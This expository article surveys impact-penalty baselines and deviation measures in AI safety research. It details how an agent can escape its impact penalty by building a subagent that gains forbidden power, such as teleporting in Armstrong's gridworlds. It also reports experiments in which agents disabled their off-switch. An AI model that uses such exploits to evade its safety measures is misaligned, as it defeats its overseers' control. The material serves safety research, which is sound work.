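# How the choice of impact baseline decides which subagent exploits succeed

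## Impact penalties, baselines and subagents

An impact penalty reduces an artificial agent's reward in proportion to how far the world has moved from a reference state, called the baseline. The agent's designers express its task as a reward function, a rule that gives reward for progress on the task, and subtract the penalty from that reward. The idea comes from work on side effects in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward which actions to take. The penalty is attractive because designers don't have to list beforehand everything the agent should leave alone.

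The penalty applies to one agent, though, and a capable agent could build another. If it builds a second agent, starts it and then does nothing, the second may do things that would have earned the first a large penalty. Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on impact penalties at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, showed this on small examples around 2020. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind suspected that the choice of baseline causes much of the problem. They and Alexander Turner, who had designed one of these penalties at Oregon State University, disagreed about how serious the problem is and what causes it.

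### Why charge for impact

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, began from goals that sound harmless. A very powerful system with the goal of filtering spam could achieve it by shutting down the internet. One with the goal of curing a patient's cancer could kill the patient and destroy every cell in her body. The standard repair adds clauses to the goal (don't kill anyone, don't imprison anyone), and the list has to lengthen as the system grows more powerful. Armstrong and Levinstein left the goal crude and put a price on change in general:

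U = u − μR

Here u is the reward for the task, R measures impact, and μ sets the penalty per unit of impact. u was meant to have an upper limit that the system could approach fairly easily, and R was meant to have none, so that no gain on the task could outweigh an enormous impact.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the same idea for an agent that acts in steps. At each step the agent's total reward is

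r(s, a) − β·d(s; s′)

where r(s, a) is the task reward for its action, s′ is the baseline state, d is the deviation measure (the rule that turns the difference between two states into a number), and β does the work of μ. Strictly, d applies to the state that the action leads to, and to the baseline for that same moment.

An impact penalty discourages impact without forbidding it. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent crossing a room with a vase in its path. The agent can walk round the vase and lose only a second or two, but an agent told to make an omelette has to break eggs. A ban on irreversible changes would prevent the agent from making the omelette as well as from breaking the vase, while a penalty of the right size would let it make the omelette and still give it reason to avoid the vase.

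Finding the right size for μ is hard. The obvious method is to start with μ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein doubted that this is safe, because a single step down might take the agent from useless to dangerous. They also pointed out that people can report, discuss and act on the mere fact that an AI did something, so some tasks may have no low-impact setting. In practice, then, a useful agent will usually incur some penalty, and a subagent is worth building if it gets the work done with a smaller penalty than the alternatives, even if that penalty isn't zero.

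*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives a different reason for wanting a penalty. It assumes that designers will get the reward function wrong and correct it later. If a factory robot has meanwhile smashed an expensive machine, the correction comes too late. The penalty is meant to keep the agent able to serve the right goal once somebody has worked out what it is. It therefore focuses on what the agent could still do in the world rather than on what has changed there, and this difference matters a good deal once there are two agents.

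### Four baselines on one timeline

Three of the four baselines depend on a definition of doing nothing. This is usually the noop, written ∅, an action with the same effect as if the agent had been switched off for that step.

In its summary of the field, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the no-action baseline as a way to measure impact and constrain behaviour, not as a standard for how well an agent has performed. Doing nothing can lead to bad outcomes, but as Krakovna and co-workers put it in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), the agent did not cause them, and the baseline is meant to exclude them from the penalty.

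Suppose a candle is burning down by itself in a room. The agent opens a window (a₀), crosses the room (a₁) and nudges a glass marble (a₂), which starts to roll towards the edge of a table and will fall and break two steps later. It is now t = 3.

```
                     t = 0         t = 1         t = 2         t = 3 (now)     later
actual path          s₀ ---a₀--->  s₁ ---a₁--->  s₂ ---a₂--->  s₃
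starting state       s₀
inaction             s₀ ---∅---->  ·  ---∅---->  ·  ---∅---->  s₃⁽⁰⁾
stepwise inaction                                s₂ ---∅---->  s₃⁽²⁾
  with rollouts                                  s₂ ---∅---->  s₃⁽²⁾ ---∅--->  ...
  compared with                                  s₂ ---a₂--->  s₃    ---∅--->  ...
```

The number in brackets marks the moment at which the imagined course of events leaves the real one.

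The *starting-state baseline* sets s′ₜ = s₀. It compares the current room with the room as it was when the agent was first switched on: tall candle, shut window, marble at rest. The shorter candle counts as a change, although the agent did not cause it.

The *inaction baseline*, s′ₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾, is the state the world would now be in if the agent had taken only noops since the start. The candle is short in that world too, so it adds nothing to the penalty. The open window still adds to the penalty at every step until it is closed.

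Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, s′ₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, which is the state the world would now be in if the agent had acted as it did up to the last step and then done nothing. The window is open in both the actual state and the baseline, so it adds no further penalty, and only the nudge to the marble counts.

At t = 3, however, the nudge has only moved the marble an inch. By the time the marble breaks, the baseline starts from a state where it was already rolling, so the marble breaks there too and the penalty misses the breakage. *Stepwise inaction with rollouts* addresses this with inaction rollouts, which are forecasts of what would follow from a state if the agent did nothing from then on. The agent runs one from its current state and another from the stepwise baseline, and the penalty compares the two. The marble breaks only in the first forecast, so the agent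 is penalized for the breakage when it gives the nudge. Turner and colleagues compared the forecasts at a single later moment, while Krakovna and colleagues added up the differences over all later steps.

Armstrong and Levinstein use a version of the inaction baseline that compares the actual world with one in which the AI never came on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagined the start signal travelling down a wire through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. If X means that the signal arrives and ¬X means that it doesn't, an AI has low impact when the world given X looks much like the world given ¬X. People could still notice an AI that is on but takes only noops, so Armstrong and Levinstein also wanted to box the system so that nobody outside could tell whether it was running. Krakovna and colleagues treat never turning on and taking only noops as the same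 baseline under different definitions of inaction, and the subagent arguments mostly use noops. A later review, Naiff and Goel's *Low-impact agency* (2023), calls the inaction baseline "initial inaction" and the stepwise baseline "future inaction".

### Measuring the deviation

A baseline specifies only what the current state is compared with. The deviation measure turns that comparison into a number. Simply counting physical differences doesn't work, because any action rearranges atoms across the whole future.

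Armstrong and Levinstein's main proposal was to describe the world by an enormous number of unrelated coarse features. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They called this *twenty billion questions*. Each possible set of answers V_w is a cell, and the penalty is the largest gap, over all cells, between its probability with the AI on and its probability with the AI off:

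R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

Nobody has to measure the features accurately, because the AI estimates the gap from its own predictions. The hope is that a system can't acquire great power without disturbing at least some of them. The choice of features still matters, as an argument retold by Naiff and Goel illustrates. An AI might work out that its actions have very slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial compared with that shift.

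Armstrong and Levinstein also suggested alternatives, such as measuring how much a later observer would need to know to tell that the AI had ever been on. These have played little part in the subagent debate. Armstrong's later posts also use a simpler form of twenty billion questions, which measures the difference in the expected value of many variables between the current state and the baseline. From here on, "twenty billion questions" refers to this simpler form.

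*Relative reachability*, from Krakovna and colleagues, counts lost options. The reachability of a state y from a state s, written R(s; y), is 1 if the agent is already at y, 0 if it can never get there, and in between it shrinks with the number of steps the agent needs by the best route. The measure is the average loss over all states:

d(s; s′) = average over y of max(0, R(s′; y) − R(s; y))

Breaking a vase puts every state with that vase intact out of reach. Breaking a hundred puts far more states out of reach, so the penalty is larger. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline, would give the same penalty for one vase as for a hundred. This failure appeared in experiments, where the agent pushed a box permanently into a corner when it could have pushed it somewhere recoverable.

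*Attainable utility*, from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, which are reward functions used only to measure how much the agent's abilities have changed. For each one, Vᵢ(s) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect from state s if it dropped its task and pursued only that auxiliary reward, with later reward counting for less. The deviation is the average of |Vᵢ(s) − Vᵢ(s′)| over the auxiliary rewards. The original formula compares taking an action with taking the noop in the same state, so the stepwise baseline is built in. It also divides the result by the agent's total ability so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter.

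Almost any auxiliary rewards apparently work. Turner and colleagues drew them at random and tested agents in gridworlds, which are simulated boards of squares that an agent moves around. As few as five random reward functions made the agent cautious, though the simplest version, which looked only one step ahead, still disabled its own off-switch.

### Rises, falls and whose abilities count

Krakovna and colleagues noticed that relative reachability and attainable utility share a general form:

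d(s; s′) = Σ w·f(V(s) − V(s′))

The sum runs over everything the measure tracks. Each V scores a state in one respect, w is a weight, and the summary function f determines which kinds of change are penalized. The simpler version of "Twenty billion questions" also fits this formula, with V as the expected value of a feature.

The sources disagree about the order of subtraction. Armstrong subtracts the baseline from the current state, as in the line above. Krakovna and colleagues, and Naiff and Goel after them, subtract the current state from the baseline. This is more of a nuisance than it sounds, because both camps use the function max(0, x), often under the name ReLU, and it means opposite things in their hands: a charge for gaining ability in Armstrong's posts and a charge for losing it in Krakovna's paper. Here the order is always current minus baseline, so a positive x is a rise. Then:

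- f(x) = max(0, x) charges for rises;
- f(x) = max(0, −x) charges for falls;
- f(x) = |x| charges for both, and equals the other two added together.

Turner and colleagues gave a reason to penalize increases in an agent's abilities as well as decreases, even though it seems odd to penalize an agent for becoming more able. Suppose that if the agent did nothing, its operators would shut it down. An agent that hides from them can still do things that a shut-down agent can't, so its abilities have increased relative to the baseline, and a penalty on decreases alone doesn't discourage the hiding. Experiments by Krakovna and colleagues support this for the inaction baseline. Agents penalized only for decreases disabled their off-switch, while agents penalized for change in either direction left it alone. The drawback of penalizing both is that it also discourages improvements that people would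 welcome.

Impact measures also differ in whose abilities V describes. Naiff and Goel call a measure *indexical* if it depends on what this particular agent could attain, much as the meaning of "I" depends on who is speaking. Attainable utility and relative reachability are both indexical. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) likewise notes in passing that the futures attainable utility preservation protects are the agent's own options. Twenty billion questions, the standard example of a non-indexical measure in Armstrong's post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, counts a change in the Shanghai index the same way whichever agent caused it.

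| Measure | What V scores | Usual charge | Indexical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | The expected value of a feature of the world | Rises and falls | No |
| Relative reachability | How quickly the agent could reach a given state | Falls | Yes |
| Attainable utility | How much auxiliary reward the agent could collect | Rises and falls | Yes |

The "usual charge" is only what each measure's inventors chose. Any of the summary functions can be used with any of the measures, and Armstrong's analysis depends on considering increases and decreases separately.

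### What counts as an exploit

A subagent is a separate agent that the first agent builds and starts. It is also called a "successor" if the first agent then permanently stops acting. Concern about subagents predates impact penalties and applies to other kinds of agents too. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which introduces Jessica Taylor's work on agents that optimise only mildly, notes that an agent content with good-enough results might still build a ruthless optimiser to get them.

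Armstrong and Levinstein came close to the problem in 2017, when they considered what would happen if their AI rewrote itself. They wrote that one could argue that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future copies were at least as restrained, but they did not find this fully reassuring. Their doubt was justified, because the agent is committed to keeping a particular number low. If that number describes the agent itself, keeping it low doesn't require the agent to make its subagent careful.

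Building a subagent is an exploit when the builder gets more task reward for less penalty than it could have alone, while the effects the penalty was meant to prevent still happen. If a robot builds a second robot to carry half the boxes and neither breaks anything, the first has only delegated work, and the penalty has worked as intended.

In an exchange beneath Armstrong's post, Krakovna argued that creating a subagent does incur a penalty if the auxiliary rewards are well chosen. Armstrong replied that this penalty must also exceed the penalty for not creating one. Designers want the agent to do *something*, he argued, so they will have set the penalty low enough for some useful action to be worthwhile. Creating a subagent with very fine control over the measured quantities could easily incur a smaller penalty than any safe way of being useful. Krakovna agreed that the comparison with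 acting alone was the one to make.

### The button gridworld

A small board from Armstrong's post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) illustrates most of the arguments. The agent, A, can move one square at a time, horizontally or vertically. It can also handle objects in the eight squares around it, speak, or do nothing. Just to its west are three loose parts that it can assemble into a subagent, SA, with the same range of actions.

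A blue button lies to the east. The task reward is 1 the first time any robot moves onto it, discounted by a factor γ (a number between 0 and 1) for every turn that has passed. The single auxiliary reward, R, is 1 the first time any robot moves onto a red button, which does nothing for the task and exists only to define the penalty. A starts eight moves from the red button, so the most it could get from R is γ⁸. With no subagent, the value at any other square is γ^d, where d is the number of moves from that square to the red button.

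With γ = 0.9, the starting value, γ⁸, is about 0.43. On a square next to the red button it is 0.9, a rise of 0.47. Fifteen moves away it is about 0.21, a fall of 0.22. Nothing on the board moves unless a robot moves it, so the starting-state and inaction baselines are the same here, and both stay at γ⁸ throughout the game.

Two routes lead to the blue button. A straight corridor passes close to the red button and would take a subagent 9 turns. A long, winding corridor takes A 28 turns and always keeps it at least eight moves from the red button. Without the one-way door just west of the blue button, which only lets robots through eastwards, the last stretch of the long route would be fewer than eight moves from the red button.

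If the penalty is heavy and applies to increases, A must take the long route when acting alone, and its reward at γ = 0.9 is about 0.05. A 9-turn trip would give about 0.39. By using a subagent, A could gain the difference, minus the reward lost to discounting while it builds the subagent.

For readers who want a reason to keep a robot away from the red button, Armstrong suggests supposing that a robot that lingers there has a small chance of letting the AI out of its box and into the real world. In an earlier version of the example, the agent could reach the red button only by acquiring the power to teleport, and the penalty was meant to stop it from doing so. In both versions, closeness to the red button stands for dangerous power. V is defined by what A could do about the button, so a second robot can stand right beside it without changing V, provided that the robot won't press the button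 itself and A can't order it to.

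## The case for resetting the baseline at every step, and the subagent that acts after the reset

Krakovna's group and Turner's group both supported the stepwise inaction baseline in 2019. They found that each of the two older baselines gives an agent working alone an incentive to do something its designers wouldn't want, and that resetting the baseline at every step removes both incentives. Armstrong's 2020 objection depends on a property that Turner's group had listed as an advantage.

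### Interference and offsetting

Under the starting-state baseline, an agent is penalized for changes it didn't cause, such as the candle burning down. Turner and colleagues give the example of a clock with moving hands. A robot could lower its penalty by stopping the clock. This kind of interference matters more when the robot would be stopping a person going about their business.

Under the inaction baseline, the clock also runs in the imagined world, so the agent gains nothing by stopping it. But this baseline causes a problem once the agent has done something useful. Turner and colleagues imagine a robot whose job is to rescue things that people have thrown away by mistake. It saves a vase and collects its reward. The vase is gone in the baseline, so it counts as a departure from the baseline for as long as it stays intact. The robot can end the resulting penalty by throwing the vase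 out again, which is called offsetting.

To see how strong the incentive is, suppose an intact vase adds a penalty of 1 point per step, and the robot rescues it with 17 steps left. Keeping the vase adds 17 points of penalty. Throwing it back straight away adds only 2 or 3, and the robot already has its reward. With a stepwise baseline, the robot is penalized 1 point in the step when it rescues the vase. From the next step on, the vase is safe both in the actual world and in the baseline, so keeping it adds no penalty, while throwing it out would be a new change with a new penalty. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this advantage to timing, because the agent receives the penalty for a transition only once, together with the reward for it, and isn't penalized again after the job is finished.

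Turner and colleagues also considered how other people respond to the agent. On their account, using the starting-state baseline means assuming that the world was in good order when the agent started, and using the inaction baseline means assuming that it would end up in good order if the agent did nothing. The stepwise baseline allows for a world, including the people in it, that keeps adjusting to what the agent does. If a delivery robot starts using the front hall, the residents will probably move their bicycles, and nobody wants the robot to keep being penalized for the moved bicycles as long as it operates.

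Their remaining reason is that under this baseline "not acting incurs zero penalty". Penalties are never negative, so no action can have a lower penalty than doing nothing. The agent therefore has no reason to stop a clock or throw out a vase just to lower its penalty.

### The Sushi and Vase experiments

Krakovna and colleagues designed one gridworld to test for interference and another to test for offsetting. In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt moves a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. On the way, the agent can either push the dish off the belt by walking into it or leave the dish alone. Both routes take the same number of steps. A well-behaved agent lets the person eat the sushi.

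In the Vase world, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The designers want the agent to take the vase off and then stay put. An agent that offsets takes the vase off, collects the points and puts it back.

The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, a simple method that stores a value for every combination of state and action and updates it as rewards come in. They trained for 10,000 episodes, acting at random to begin with, steadily less so over the first 9,000 episodes, and not at all in the last 1,000. The experimenters gave them a perfect model of what a noop would lead to. Scores are averages over 20 random seeds, on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is interfering or offsetting.

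For every penalty in each world, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the weight β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one with the highest performance score, which the agent never saw. A penalty that scored 0 had therefore failed at all eight weights.

| Baseline | Sushi (relative reachability and attainable utility) | Vase (all penalties) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi off the belt; score 0 | Leaves the vase off the belt |
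| Inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Puts the vase back in five of eight variants, and some of the time in a sixth |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | Leaves the sushi alone | Leaves the vase off the belt |

In the Sushi world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. It had nothing to gain by touching the dish and mostly didn't. Adding a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty with the starting-state baseline made the agent worse, lowering its score to 0. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, and it could prevent that loss by taking the dish off the belt.

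The simpler measure, which depends only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline state, didn't cause interference even when the baseline was the starting state. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a short account of both groups' results, suggests that it avoided interference for the wrong reason. On a moving belt, the agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty stays at its maximum and can't influence the agent's choice.

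The Vase results under the inaction baseline are less uniform. The agent offset under most of the measures Krakovna and colleagues tried, but it never did under two variants. Both variants depended only on whether a state could be reached at all, however long it took, and penalized only losses. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so these variants didn't penalize it and the agent had nothing to offset. Under one variant of attainable utility, the agent avoided offsetting some of the time, which Krakovna and colleagues attribute to incomplete learning. With the stepwise baseline, the agent didn't offset under any variant.

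Turner and colleagues ran their own versions of these tests with attainable utility. In one, the starting-state agent blocked a pallet sliding towards a person, although its task didn't require it. In another, the inaction agent rescued a vase and then put it back on the belt to break. The stepwise agent did neither. The two groups implemented their comparisons separately, so their agreement gives the results some added support.

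Krakovna and colleagues always combined the stepwise baseline with rollouts, so their results can't show which of the two prevented interference and offsetting. Turner and colleagues included a simpler agent that used the stepwise baseline without rollouts. It also passed the tests for both behaviors, which suggests that the stepwise baseline is enough to prevent them.

None of these worlds contained a subagent or the means to build one. Turner's agents could move in four directions or do nothing. They shared their boards with belts, a pallet and a pacing human, but they had not built any of these and could not program them. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that such tests might miss bad incentives they hadn't considered, and they called avoiding the known ones a bare minimum for a safe and useful agent.

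### Why the penalty vanishes

Suppose an agent A has built a subagent, SA, and switched it on. Between t = 40 and t = 41, SA knocks down a wall while A stands still. The stepwise baseline for A's penalty at t = 41 is the state that would have followed from the actual state at t = 40 if A had done nothing. SA would still have knocked down the wall, so the wall is down in both the baseline and the actual state, and A receives no penalty for it.

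The same thing happens at every later step. Whenever A takes ∅, the baseline s′ₜ is sₜ itself, and the penalty is

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = d(sₜ; sₜ) = 0

The argument doesn't depend on what SA did in between. It requires only that, under the deviation measure, a state doesn't deviate from itself. Relative reachability has this property because no state is harder to reach from sₜ than from sₜ. Attainable utility has it because A's prospects are the same on both sides of the subtraction. Twenty billion questions has it too, although it isn't indexical. Krakovna had suspected that even this measure would fail with a stepwise baseline, and Armstrong confirmed it in February 2020.

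Armstrong added a qualification for worlds where chance plays a part. The actual state and the imagined one may then come out differently although A did nothing in both, and the penalty becomes a mixture of impact and noise. Turner's original formula escapes even this complication. It compares the expected value of taking an action with the expected value of taking ∅ from the same state, and when the action is ∅ the two terms are identical:

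|Q(s, ∅) − Q(s, ∅)| = 0

where Q(s, a) is the auxiliary reward that the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that reward.

Turner and colleagues had counted this property as a strength, and it does remove any reason for an idle agent to start meddling. But an agent with a job to do is penalized for many of the steps the job requires. If one early action would let it stop working while the job carries on, that action avoids all the later penalties. The allowance for people has a similar side effect. A baseline that includes whatever other agents have done since the last step also includes whatever SA has done, because the formula doesn't distinguish SA from a resident moving a bicycle.

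Once SA starts work, then, A can keep its penalty at zero permanently by doing nothing, as long as SA doesn't prevent that. Armstrong observes in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that we therefore only need to examine the steps up to SA's creation. A large enough penalty on those steps would still deter A from building SA.

### An assembly that costs nothing

In the button gridworld, the steps can incur no penalty as long as none of them changes the most that A could get from the auxiliary reward. That maximum is 0.43 at the start when γ = 0.9.

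A first builds SA's body without legs. A doesn't move while doing this, so it stays eight moves from the red button. SA stands next to A and might be one square nearer to the button, but A would need at least one turn to finish building it, which cancels the advantage. A's best plan for the auxiliary reward is therefore still to walk to the button itself. The actual state and the baseline both have the value 0.43, so the penalty is zero.

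Next A programs SA to do nothing for its first two turns, after which SA may do whatever A has chosen for it. The penalty is again zero, because programming a body without legs doesn't change the length of A's route.

Then A attaches the legs and switches SA on. A second robot is now free to move, which could trigger a penalty, but SA's two idle turns prevent this. The value of a state is calculated as if A heads for the red button at once. Both robots move one square per turn, so a subagent that starts at most one square ahead and waits for two turns can't reach the button before A or catch up with A to obstruct it. The value stays at 0.43, so A incurs no penalty for switching SA on.

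Without the wait, A could incur a penalty. If SA stood one square nearer to the red button and its program sent it there, it would press the button after seven turns instead of eight. The value would rise from 0.43 to 0.48, and A would be penalized for the difference.

After activation, A does nothing and incurs no penalty. SA waits two turns, then walks nine turns down the straight corridor to the blue button. If the assembly takes fewer than 17 turns, the task reward arrives sooner than if A had walked the 28-turn corridor.

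If A took the short route itself and passed next to the red button, its penalties on the way there would total at least 0.47, before the designers applied any weight. SA makes the trip without any penalty.

The two-turn wait works because the robots are equally fast. For a subagent that could outrun A or change the world in some larger way, Armstrong sketches a more general program. If A pursues the auxiliary reward, SA must help or hinder it just enough to keep A's prospects where they were. Once it is clear that A is doing something else, SA is free to act. A intends to do nothing, so SA is free almost immediately. The penalty depends on a prediction of what would happen if A went after the red button, so SA has to keep A's prospects where they were only in that case.

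It is harder to say how often A could build such a subagent without penalty outside a gridworld. Armstrong acknowledges that A would probably use up resources in making SA, which SA would then have to replace, and that A could carelessly build SA where it blocks A's own path. Replying to a reader who took the argument to be about copies of the agent, Armstrong clarified that most subagents might well change A's prospects, but the exploit needs only one design that doesn't and an agent clever enough to find it.

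Building the SA only has to incur a smaller penalty than acting alone, as Armstrong argued in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. In the figures above, a badly programmed SA that raised the value to 0.48 would incur a one-time penalty of about 0.05 for A, while making the same trip in person would incur at least 0.47.

### The teleporter world

The button gridworld leaves some doubt about whether anything bad has happened, because SA walks past a red button without pressing it. In Armstrong's earlier example, from *Appendix* (2020), a real power is at stake.

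A stands in a very long corridor with the blue button at the far end. In this version it can also move diagonally. Every three squares along the top of the corridor, an alcove contains a glowing square, and any robot that steps onto one can teleport anywhere from then on. The designers don't want A to become that powerful, so they put a red button where no path leads and define an auxiliary reward of Ω for standing on it. Since only a teleporting robot could get there, A's ability to collect this reward measures how close it is to being able to teleport.

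If the nearest glowing square is k moves away, A needs k turns to reach it and one more to jump, so the value of its position is Ωγᵏ⁺¹. At the start k is 2, so with γ = 0.9 the value is 0.73Ω. One step closer to the alcove raises it to 0.81Ω, and one step farther away lowers it to 0.66Ω. If both rises and falls are penalized, either step incurs a penalty between 0.07Ω and 0.08Ω, which is enough to deter A when Ω is large. The alcoves alternate between one and two squares deep and are spaced so that A can zigzag along the corridor while staying exactly two moves from a teleporter. With one agent, the penalty therefore works as its designers hoped, and A walks to the blue button without ever acquiring the power.

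If A has building materials next to it, it can assemble SA in a square to one side without changing its own distance from the alcove. A's quickest way to the red button is still to go to the glowing square itself, so no step of the assembly incurs a penalty. A then does nothing while SA walks two squares to the alcove, gains the ability to teleport and jumps to the blue button on its third turn. When SA gains that ability, the stepwise baseline also contains an SA that has just gained it, so A's penalty is zero. A does better by building SA whenever its own walk would take more than three turns longer than the assembly, as it would in a very long corridor.

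Turner asked how A would earn anything from SA's visit to the blue button. Armstrong answered that the reward required only that some robot be on the button, and that if it required A itself, SA could carry A there. Turner also wanted the argument to state openly that A can make requests of SA and write any program into it, including programs whose next move depends on earlier events as well as the present state. Turner accepted this as a legitimate extension of A's abilities, and Armstrong replied that it was already implied by A's ability to manipulate anything within reach.

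The extension limits how far the example applies to the agents of 2019, which could push a crate but couldn't have built a robot. This limit matters less for the penalty's purpose, because Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to restrain systems powerful enough to shut down the internet, and such a system could presumably write a two-line program.

### Krakovna's reply

Krakovna didn't think the stepwise baseline without rollouts was worth discussing here. She replied that it fails to penalize *any* delayed effect, with or without a subagent. On this view, SA is one more thing the agent has set in motion, like the marble rolling towards the edge of the table, and the remedy is to add rollouts, as Krakovna and colleagues had already proposed.

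The reply involves conceding that the exploit works against the stepwise baseline without rollouts. This qualifies the original argument for that baseline, because penalizing each transition only once, when it happens, means penalizing a delayed effect when almost none of it has occurred. The stepwise comparison prevents interference and offsetting, but rollouts must account for everything the agent starts and leaves running.

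Krakovna is right that the formula treats a rolling marble and a subagent alike, but an agent can make more use of a subagent. A marble does one thing, and the agent has to aim it beforehand. SA can go around obstacles, respond to events that A didn't foresee and keep working for as long as there is work to do. A formula that doesn't count delayed effects fails to penalize some accidents when the agent works alone. Once the agent can build a subagent, it can have nearly all of its task done as a delayed effect.

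The one-step comparison is also still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline for Turner's reasons, one of which is that doing nothing incurs no penalty. It measures a side effect by the difference between Q(s, a) and Q(s, ∅), where ∅ is doing nothing.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) also builds on attainable utility and a comparison with a noop, but handles successors with a separate rule. Nayebi's agent has five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping its off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and, last, doing its task. The model includes an action for creating a new agent, and any agent created this way inherits all five goals. A subagent in the teleporter world would then have its own low-impact goal discouraging it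 from stepping onto the glowing square, whatever A's penalty was.

Applying such a rule requires detecting when the agent has created another agent. This is possible in Nayebi's model because creating an agent is a labelled action. In Armstrong's gridworlds, however, A just fits some loose parts together, and Armstrong doubted that anyone could find a general way to identify a subagent. Nayebi doesn't rely on inheritance alone, since an attacker might overwrite the inherited goals. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever misbehave, but checking the agent's conduct over a limited number of steps is feasible.

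## Whether rollouts catch what a subagent does later

Krakovna proposed adding inaction rollouts to address the problem that SA could be built without penalty. When A switches SA on, the forecast from the actual state contains a working subagent, and the forecast from the stepwise baseline contains an idle one. Anything SA goes on to do should therefore appear as a difference between the two. The size of A's penalty depends on how the designers turn the two forecasts into a number, and on whether SA does in the world what it does in the forecast. Armstrong thought that a clever builder could make SA act differently from the forecast.

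### From two forecasts to one number

Turner and colleagues used rollouts to deal with an off-switch rather than a subagent. In their example, an agent shuts down unless it disables the switch in one of its first two steps, and its only auxiliary reward is a point for every step it stays on. With γ = 0.9, disabling the switch immediately makes 1/(1 − γ) = 10 points attainable. Waiting one step still leaves γ/(1 − γ) = 9 attainable, because the agent can disable the switch on the next. A one-step comparison therefore gives a penalty of only 1 for escaping a shutdown in which the agent would have lost all 10 points.

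Their solution was to look further ahead. In their gridworld tests, the planning agents simulated taking an action and then doing nothing until time step 9, and compared the auxiliary reward still attainable at that point with what would be attainable if they had done nothing from the start. By then, an agent that had disabled its off switch would still be on, while one that had done nothing would be off.

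To count effects at every later step, Krakovna and colleagues defined the *rollout value* of a state s as

RV(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵏ·V(sₖ)

where sₖ is the state that k noops lead to from s, and the sum runs from k = 0 upwards. The weights (1 − γ)γᵏ add up to 1, so RV is an average of V over the whole future, with earlier steps counting for more. The penalty then has RV where it previously had V:

d(s; s′) = Σ w·f(RV(s) − RV(s′))

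In a world without chance, a program can work out RV one step at a time:

RV(s) = (1 − γ)·V(s) + γ·RV(I(s))

where I(s) is the state after one noop. The recursion printed in the paper multiplies the last term by an extra (1 − γ), which doesn't agree with the sum. If V is 1 forever, its average must be 1, but with γ = 0.9 the printed version gives about 0.11.

Krakovna and colleagues' kind of rollout was restricted to worlds without chance. They also tested agents in Turner's off-switch world, but that world involves chance, so they had no results there for the stepwise baseline with this kind of rollout.

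### A vase that breaks three steps later

Let V be a plain feature of the world, equal to 1 while a particular vase is whole and 0 once it is broken. A switches SA on and then does nothing. SA breaks the vase three steps later. Without SA, the vase would have stayed whole. With γ = 0.9:

- with SA, RV = 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 0.271;
- without SA, RV = 1;
- the penalty is 1 − 0.271 = 0.729, which is γ³.

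A receives this penalty when it creates SA, before SA has done anything. The stepwise baseline without rollouts would have given a penalty of 0, so Krakovna's remedy works on this example.

Other ways of comparing the two courses of events give very different figures:

| Comparison | Vase breaks after 3 steps | Vase breaks after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full rollout | 0.729 | 0.005 |
| Single point, 2 steps ahead | 0 | 0 |
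| Single point, 10 steps ahead | 1 | 0 |
| Inaction baseline, discounted total | 7.29 | 0.05 |

A comparison at a single point can miss what SA does afterwards. If the designers look two steps ahead, A only has to program SA to wait for three. Nayebi's low-impact term, in its single-round form, compares beliefs about the world one step apart, so it would also give 0 here. Attainable utility can partly account for later actions, because its V at the chosen moment depends on what A could still achieve afterwards. If SA is about to break the vase and A is too far away to stop it, V may fall before the vase breaks.

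The full rollout has no cutoff, but its weights shrink quickly when γ is 0.9. A's penalty for a breakage 50 steps away is then about 0.5% of the penalty for an immediate one. Turner and colleagues used γ = 0.996 by default, and with that value in the rollout formula the figure would be 82%. Designers therefore determine how far ahead the forecast effectively reaches when they choose γ.

Delay alone doesn't make A's discounted penalty smaller for using a subagent than for acting directly. If A broke the vase itself at step 3, it would incur a penalty of 1 at that step. A discounts later penalties just as it discounts later rewards, so when it creates SA, that future penalty is worth 0.9³ = 0.729, exactly the penalty it incurs for creating SA. For a feature like this one, the rollout removes the advantage that SA had under the plain stepwise baseline, provided the rollout and A's own discounting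 use the same γ. The vase's owners may still object to discounting the damage, since a vase broken 50 steps later is just as broken.

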